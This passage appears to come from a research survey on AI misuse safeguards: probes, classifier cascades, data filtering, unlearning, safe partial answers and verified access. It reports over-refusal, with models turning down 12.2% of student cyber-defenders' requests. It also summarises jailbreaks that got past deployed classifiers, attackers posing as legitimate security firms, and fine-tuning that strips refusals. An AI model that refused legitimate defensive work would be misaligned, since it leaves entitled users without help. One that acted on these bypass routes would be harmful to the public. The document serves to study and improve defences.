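A probe takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

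A probe that judged each token separately would cause many false alarms. One high score is enough to stop an answer, and a long answer gives the probe hundreds of chances to be wrong. If a spurious high score occurred at one token in 100,000, about 0.6% of harmless 600-token answers would stop. The probe therefore learns from the average raw score of the last 16 tokens:

average *z* = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

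If the threshold is zero and 15 tokens score −2 while one scores +10, the average is −1.25 and the answer continues. Without smoothing, the single +10 would have stopped it. In a harmful passage where all 16 tokens score +1, the average is +1 and the answer stops. A window that is too long also hurts performance, and about 16 tokens worked best in the tests. In operation, the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

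Training was also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score unfinished ones. A harmless opening may lead to a harmful answer in one example and a harmless answer in another, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. This lets the probe rate the opening as harmless without penalty, and it heavily penalises confident false alarms.

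On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which would be a problem if it were the only filter. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

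The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as its first stage. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier, and the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. In the cost formula, *c*₁ is now close to zero and *r* is 0.055, so the average cost is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold saving.

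### How much the successor improved

The table gives the results for each version. Computation is relative to the rebuilt older system, and refusals are a share of real traffic.

| System | Computing cost | Refusal rate | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) |
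| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) |

The clearest gain is a large reduction in the computation that the filters need. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher if the same classifier guarded a model that needs less computation to run.

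Refusals fell less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct if the old rate was 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older system and ran it on real traffic, it had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. At that rate, the older filter would cause about 7,300 false alarms a day in the earlier example of a large service, not 38,000.

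The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations, under rules about chemical weapons only. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the filter flagged during a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, under rules about all four kinds of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so progress looks larger when measured from that figure than from 0.38%. Some of the fall from 1.74% to 0.073% probably came from stricter limits on refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt system's thresholds so that it refused only 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

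Adding the probe raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. This may be worthwhile for a developer because it cuts filtering costs by seven-eighths, but users got slightly more false alarms.

The evidence on protection favours the newer systems, but it is weaker than the precision of the four rates might suggest. The last rate reflects a single attack, so a second would have doubled it. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. If every query were an independent attempt, chance would produce a difference this favourable about one time in 20. But the queries aren't independent, because one red-teamer may send thousands. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions along the way, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

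### Who tested the filters, and on what

Anthropic ran all the campaigns in the table, chose the questions and graded the answers with its own language models. All the questions were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how the same methods would perform against fraud or cyberattacks.

The red-teamers in these campaigns may also have been weaker than the most capable attackers. None of them found a jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade, the version without the probe, to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. They do not report a comparable success against the final system, but red-teamers sent that system about a third as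 many queries.

When Anthropic announced the final system, it wrote that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) later tested an attack available to a well-resourced adversary on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The attack got past the deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time on 25 harmful biology prompts, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

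That small loss matters because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which gives some protection even when the filter fails. Two earlier attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard GPQA questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. A criminal who can't check the chemistry would have trouble using answers of that quality. The May result removes much of that protection against attackers with enough skill and money, although the filters may still stop the many who have neither.

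### Whether the savings carry over to cyber requests

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tried the same approach on cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, to detect requests for help with such attacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's filters, these probes score only the request.

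The computing savings do carry over. A probe alone uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to have a language model judge each request. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, with about a fiftieth of the computing, though they warn that the margins of error are wide.

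A standard probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts, some of them about a million tokens long. Training it on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing how the probe combines its scores brought a similar improvement. The revised probe averages its scores over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, and it missed only 3% of the attacks.

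Accuracy is harder to achieve in cybersecurity, because many legitimate requests closely resemble attacks. The table compares the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected with two Gemini models acting as filters. The harmless security questions include requests to explain a famous breach or review code for flaws.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
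| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Direct attack requests missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks reworded to evade the filter missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |

Pro flagged about half as many harmless security questions as Flash but missed nearly twice as many direct attacks. The probe matched the better model on each of those measures, so on those two together it improved on either model. It did worse than both on multi-turn and reworded attacks, and it flagged more ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

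These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from a month of all kinds of traffic. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. If errors were independent, that rate would interrupt about half of all 100-request sessions. Consulting a larger model in doubtful cases helps, but Flash itself flagged one in seven of the harmless security questions.

When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, they also had to decide how much each kind of error mattered. They gave errors on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and errors on harmless security questions a weight of 2, partly because ordinary requests are far more common. They state that blocking an occasional security question is acceptable. The hospital engineer's question about the flaw in her server is one of these harmless security questions, and the selected probe flagged about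 one in 15 of them.

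## Changing what a model learns and how it declines

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run these open-weight models without filters or account checks. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to Bengio and colleagues, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. The only lasting safeguards for open-weight models are those the developer builds into the weights. These safeguards have to survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples that can undo a model's refusals.

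Developers of closed models can use the same techniques in addition to filters. For them, a technique is worth having if it stops attacks that get past the filters or lets them set the filters less strictly.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that has never read about a dangerous procedure will have trouble explaining it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

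Their filter has two stages. A program first checks whether each document contains at least two terms from a long list, such as "pathogen". About 92% don't and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then reads the rest and removes those it scores as dangerous. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. For most of the training data, though, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

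O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. A model can get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

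The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

Filtering failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when given the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. A model that can search the web could find such a paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find it too, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a novice, who might find the paper but need the model to explain it.

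Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in science, code, maths or prose. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 percentage points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin. Because the unfiltered model, which Anthropic describes only as medium-sized, had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, the experiment can't show how much filtering would remove from a frontier model. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

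However, they found that a filter can perform better in testing than in use. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of those they tried on test documents written by language models. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without a filter.

The losses from filtering are mainly in neighbouring subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. When they removed the biology articles from the Wikipedia text used to train a small model, the model became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A more precise filter would reduce this loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level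 data filtering* (2026) reports that developers can filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, at reasonable cost and without perfect labels.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering has to happen before training, which is very expensive to repeat, so researchers have long tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which is called unlearning. One such method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the model that scramble its internal activity only when it processes dangerous text. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking protected about as well as filtering until the model was trained further. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

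This is probably because unlearning mostly changes whether the model uses its knowledge, while the knowledge stays in the weights. Retraining then only has to reverse small changes, which takes far less data than teaching the model virology from scratch. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples were enough.

Gradient routing avoids this problem by deciding during training where the dangerous knowledge will go. A model learns by predicting the next token and then adjusting its weights to make a better prediction more likely. The gradient, *g*, gives the direction of the adjustment for each weight, and the learning rate, η, sets its size. Normally every weight changes a little. With gradient routing, the developer sets aside a small group of weights, *R*, from the ordinary weights, *O*. When the model reads text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved weights change:

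*R* ← *R* − η*g*<sub>*R*</sub>, while *O* stays the same.

After training, the developer sets *R* to zero, and most of the dangerous knowledge should go with it.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The labels were only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deleting the reserved part, the researchers retrained the model on virology. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than normal on hazardous biology papers and only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

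Shilov and colleagues improved the method by also using text labelled as safe. While the model trains on this text, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no reliable label can change both groups of weights. This matters because labels are never complete. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly those weights.

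Researchers measured the effect by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled text. A data filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

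In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then counted how many steps of retraining restored it. It took 50 steps after an ordinary unlearning method and 350 after the new method. It also took 350 steps for a model whose training data had been filtered to remove biology and all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method kept some of the knowledge of those neighbouring subjects that the filter removed, but it made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

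*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer of the model a separate module of neurons for each subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. The modules for each subject can be turned on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A developer who used filtering would have to train 16 models to get the same versions.

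Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General performance did not suffer, and the gap between having a module on and off grew with model size. The results are encouraging, but they measure how well the model predicts text, which may be a poor guide to what someone could do with it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

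### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to refuse to write it.

Much of the biology a weapon-maker needs is specific and rare. Few people other than virologists have any use for a method of making a virus spread more easily. A model that lacks it is less useful to virologists but can still explain how vaccines work.

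Hacking is different because it takes the same skills that programmers need to fix bugs. To exploit the flaw in the hospital's server, a model has to read code, follow how data moves through it and notice where the program does something its author didn't intend. If a developer deleted every published exploit from the training data, the model would still learn most of what it needed from ordinary software. Deleting the ordinary software too would remove the coding ability that customers pay for.

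The GRAM results don't necessarily contradict this. Deleting the cybersecurity module worked about as well as deleting the virology module, but it removed the ability to predict text about cybersecurity, and a model could get much worse at that and still be able to find a flaw in a program. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. None of these studies tested whether a filtered model could still break into a computer, so the case for treating the two fields differently rests more on how the skills work than on direct experiments.

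### How long the protection lasts in an open-weight model

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is a large improvement for an open-weight biology model, but not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. WMDP and its training documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and data on real weapons would probably take more expertise. It is unknown how much of this data an attacker would need.

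O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking because filtered models could use dangerous facts from the prompt, while models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't. The combination resisted several attacks better than either safeguard alone, but it failed when they fine-tuned the model and also put the facts in the prompt. Someone who has the weights can do both, whereas the developer of a closed model can prevent the fine-tuning and screen the prompt.

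O'Brien, the lead author, has written that he worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable, presumably because a better model can do more with the documents an attacker supplies. He believes open-weight developers need new science more than larger versions of known methods.

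Outsiders cannot easily tell how far companies already rely on filtering. OpenAI says in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it filtered the training data to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, complains that the large companies reveal almost nothing about how they filter their data.

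With removable modules, a developer could also publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model on its own servers, where verified virologists could still use it, as Shilov and colleagues suggest. The virology knowledge missing from the public version would be hard to restore.

### Safe partial answers

Training can also change how a model declines. Most models have learned to judge whether a request is harmful, then either answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that a small change in wording can change that decision. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered fully when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the wording was a little more suspicious.

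For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead of guessing what the user intends. The model first learns from examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. It then practises on many requests. Other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*, and the reward is

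*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose the hospital engineer asks how an attacker would exploit the flaw. A working exploit might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the type of flaw, with advice on checking the repair, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the explanation. It doesn't rule out every unsafe answer, because a more detailed one that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn a higher reward, 0.63. Which answer training favours depends heavily on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline answers.

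Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the method was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on others, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. It was also more helpful. On 620 requests related to biological risk, it was as safe as the other version and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

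This is a better technique, not just a looser setting, when both errors are compared on the same requests. But its benefit to legitimate users is smaller than the headline result suggests. Helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless and dual-use requests. The largest gain, more than a full point, was on requests the grader classed as malicious. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point without giving anyone what they asked for. Some of the "malicious" requests probably came from legitimate users, since Yuan and colleagues say their grader leaned towards classing requests as malicious.

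Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules reached a similar verdict. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version, and found the new one more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. Among unsafe answers about biological risk, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is a stronger model than o3 and differs from it in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to its safety training.

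Later work has tried to improve the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's internal activity so that its refusals include explanations and safe alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. A good explanation may save the engineer some time, but neither method gives her the exploit she needs to test her repair. Both methods also leave the underlying knowledge in the model, so if the weights are open, someone could recover it by fine-tuning.

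### What safety training does to reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training can reduce this ability. They took s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model already trained to reason, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 refusals. In one version of the training data, each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought, and in the other it followed a long chain of reasoning about the request.

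| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) measures the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance. By that measure, the tax was 30.9 percentage points for the short refusals and 7.1 for the reasoned ones. Training on the short refusals made the model safer than at any earlier stage, but worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Five passes through 1,000 examples with almost no reasoning may have taught it to stop reasoning about mathematics too.

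Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their other results suggest that it varies a lot between models. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on a science test after training on the reasoned refusals, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written them. But its rate of harmful answers fell by less than nine points. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points in science and became no safer.

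Researchers have since found ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews one method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning and trains the model to refuse by updating only the others. It also cites a study in which shorter chains of safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity alone can't explain the damage Huang and colleagues saw. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a slight loss usually remains.

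Reasoning ability and safety can coexist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models under attack, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The comparison doesn't show how much better they would have reasoned without safety training.

### Why newer methods appear to cost less

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a Microsoft method for training models that use tools, such as a program that sends email. The model makes a plan, checks it for danger if that seems necessary, and then acts or refuses. During training, it attempts each task four times. Another language model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, which earns one point. If they tie, each earns half a point. An early refusal can therefore score higher than one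 that comes after the model has opened a sensitive file.

Agarwal and colleagues report that MOSAIC preserved or improved performance on harmless tasks. Their detailed results for three small open models are more mixed.

| Model, before → after | Score for completing harmful tasks (0 to 1) | Direct prompt injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 13% → 15% |
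| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 43% → 19% |

The two Qwen models became safer but refused more harmless tasks, while Phi-4 refused far fewer and became easier to misuse. Part of the change therefore looks like movement along the frontier between safety and usefulness. Qwen2.5 shows the strongest evidence of a real improvement, because its score on the harmless tasks it accepted also rose from 0.51 to 0.61, although its completion of harmless tasks on a different test fell from 90% to 84%. Qwen3's completion rate on that test rose from 44% to 85%, mainly because the training stopped it from reasoning in endless loops. That fix is useful, but it has little to do with whether making a model safer makes it less useful.

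Constitutional adapters change much less of the model. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude generate about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They made a similar set from a handbook on careful work that contains no moral principles. They trained a small add-on, or adapter, on each set while the model's own weights stayed frozen, and subtracted one adapter from the other to leave mainly the effect of the principles. If *W* is the original weights and Δ*W* is the difference between the adapters, the protected model uses

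*W* + α × Δ*W*,

where a larger α gives stronger protection.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the main model in the study, the adapter improved defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages by about 30 percentage points, although its training included no jailbreaks. General knowledge and school-level mathematics hardly changed. But refusals on XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench rose by 10 to 18 points, and scores for coding and tool use fell. People who use a model to write software would therefore lose more from the adapter than people who ask it general questions.

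These results differ from the safety tax partly because the training differed. Huang and colleagues updated all the weights using only refusals. MOSAIC's training includes harmless tasks and rewards the model for handling them appropriately, so refusing everything earns less reward. The adapters leave the original weights unchanged and learn from varied documents that contain no harmful requests.

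The tests differ as well. Huang and colleagues used competition mathematics and graduate-level science, where a correct answer can depend on a long chain of reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models use tools properly, and Lowet and Kurzeja used much easier mathematics. A model could lose much of its ability to solve hard problems and still pass both newer sets of tests. The newer results show that safety training needn't reduce ability as much as Huang and colleagues found, but they don't show that it leaves difficult reasoning intact. To find out, someone would need to test the newer methods on the harder problems.

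## Requests that serve both attack and defence, and access for verified users

A better filter makes fewer mistakes on requests that differ in some way it can detect. The hospital engineer's question and the criminal's don't differ at all. The argument that better filters can't help with such pairs is short:

1. Some legitimate users and some attackers send the same request.
2. A full answer is useful to both.
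3. A filter decides from the request alone.
4. Therefore the filter must answer both or refuse both, however accurate it is.

The first premise holds for the engineer's question, but it is unclear how much traffic is like that. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem, and cautions that defenders and attackers do not necessarily make the same requests in practice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analysed real prompts and classed a third of them as general knowledge. It also notes that people may ask the same model to polish a phishing email and to draft a reply that wastes a scammer's time. A good filter could tell those two requests apart.

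The second premise is weaker for partial answers. For example, an explanation of the type of flaw may help the engineer more than the criminal.

As for the third, a developer could let the filter read the whole conversation or ask users why they want to know, but the criminal can lie. Answering a random share of these requests doesn't help much either. If the model answered one in five, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one answer.

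The AI security company Irregular accepts the conclusion. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes that developers decide whether to fulfil a request based on its technical content instead of guessing at the user's intent. This would make decisions more consistent and easier to audit, but the engineer and the criminal would still get the same treatment. Irregular concedes that an attacker could split a request into harmless-looking parts.

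### The trilemma and its weakest premise

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem. They give each possible answer *a* two scores between 0 and 1. The first, *u*(*a*), is its value to a legitimate user, and the second, *m*(*a*), is its value to an attacker who puts it to the most damaging use. Let μ(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and *q* the average value that the developer insists on for legitimate users. If both kinds of user get the same mix of answers, the least help that attackers can receive is

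Γ(*q*) = the minimum of Σ μ(*a*)*m*(*a*), subject to Σ μ(*a*)*u*(*a*) ≥ *q*.

Suppose the model can refuse (worth 0 to both the engineer and the criminal), explain the cause of the flaw (0.6 to the engineer, 0.2 to the criminal) or write a working exploit (1 to both). If the developer wants the engineer to get 0.6 on average, the model can always explain, and the criminal gets 0.2. For an average of 0.8, the mix that helps the criminal least is half explanations and half exploits, which gives the criminal 0.6. A new kind of answer worth 0.8 to the engineer and 0.3 to the criminal would reduce that to 0.3. Training a model to give safe partial answers can therefore reduce how much it helps the criminal without making it less useful to the engineer.

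Wu and colleagues prove that if attackers can copy everything a safeguard sees of a legitimate user, no safeguard can guarantee that they get less than Γ(*q*). An attacker can behave exactly as the legitimate user would, and so get the same answers with the same probabilities. This holds however many questions the safeguard asks, however much computing it uses, and even if the work is spread over many sessions, because the minimums for each session add up.

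A developer therefore faces a trilemma. It can provide any two of useful answers, a guarantee that attackers get less help than the floor, and access without a credential, but not all three. If it refuses everyone, it keeps the guarantee and needs no credential. If it answers everyone, the answers are useful and no credential is needed. If it answers only people who hold a sufficiently reliable credential, it can give them useful answers and keep the guarantee.

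The theorem assumes that every useful answer also has some value to an attacker. That value can be tiny, so the floor is above zero but may be too low to matter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't measure the floor for any real task.

The theorem's weakest premise is that attackers can copy all the evidence. Wu and colleagues support it by citing attacks that beat most of twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time, and a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. These cases show that attackers can get past safeguards, but not that they are indistinguishable from legitimate users, which the theorem requires. A criminal can easily copy one question but would find it harder to copy a year of routine maintenance on the hospital's own code. Wu and colleagues count any evidence that an attacker can't copy as part of a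 credential, which keeps the theorem true but narrows what "open access" means.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, an attacker who knows how the safeguard works and adapts to it. Many criminals won't bother to adapt, and an ordinary filter can still stop them.

### What refusals cost student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, measured how often models refuse requests from defenders. It analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's configuration more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 0% for log analysis.

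Of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

The percentages are probably also too high. Campbell describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal" in a summary of the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), but the paper's definition includes polite deflections and vague answers. A program identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds.

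The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But a measure of a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than whether it contained attack-related words or a claim of authorisation, which was barely better than chance. The models therefore weren't simply matching keywords. They had apparently learned to avoid a whole subject area, which includes much defensive work.

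Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. It refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed such phrases from the refused prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try. The model refused 50% of prompts with both attack-related words and a claim of authorisation, but this figure is even less reliable, because the other published rates imply that only about ten prompts had both.

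All the requests came from defenders, so the study measures false positives but not misses. Campbell and colleagues recommend making models better at inferring users' intent, but if Wu and colleagues are right, attackers can imitate any sign of good intent that a model relies on. Campbell and colleagues also recommend that systems verify authorisation instead of trusting claims of it in a prompt, which avoids this problem.

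### How verification changes the decision

Trusted access gives verified users a version of a model with some safeguards lifted. Verification gives the developer information that doesn't depend on what the user types. In the blocking rule, this information changes *p*, the probability that the same request is harmful.

Suppose 100,000 people ask how to exploit the flaw in the hospital's software, and 1,000 of them are attackers. With the earlier values of *B* and *H*, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Now suppose that 90% of the legitimate users can get verified, but only 0.5% of the attackers can.

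| Who is asking | Legitimate users | Attackers | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% | Block |
| Verified users | 89,100 | 5 | 0.006% | Answer |
| Unverified users | 9,900 | 995 | 9.1% | Block |

The 89,100 verified users now get an answer. The other 9,900 are still blocked, as they were before, but they now look about nine times as suspicious. On questions where the developer used to answer everyone, the same effect could push the unverified group over the threshold. Verification can therefore make a model less useful to people who can't get verified.

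In this example, answering verified users would remain the right decision until about 9% of the attackers could pass the check, so the developer could tolerate a much weaker one. There is less room for error in biology, where a harmful answer could do far more damage. If it did 1,000 times as much, the threshold would drop to about one in a million, and the verified group's 0.006% would be about 56 times too high. The developer would then need a far stricter check before giving anyone the answer.

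Wu and colleagues derive a similar limit. In the simplest case, where attackers can copy everything except the credential, a developer who wants to keep attackers' help to β needs

*d* ≥ Γ(*q*) − β,

where *d* measures how well the credential separates legitimate from malicious use. For a simple pass-or-fail check, it is the difference between the two pass rates, here 90% − 0.5% = 0.895. If the floor is 0.6 and the developer wants attackers to get at most 0.1, *d* must be at least 0.5. That is necessary but may not be sufficient. To give attackers no help at all, the developer would need a credential that no attacker ever holds.

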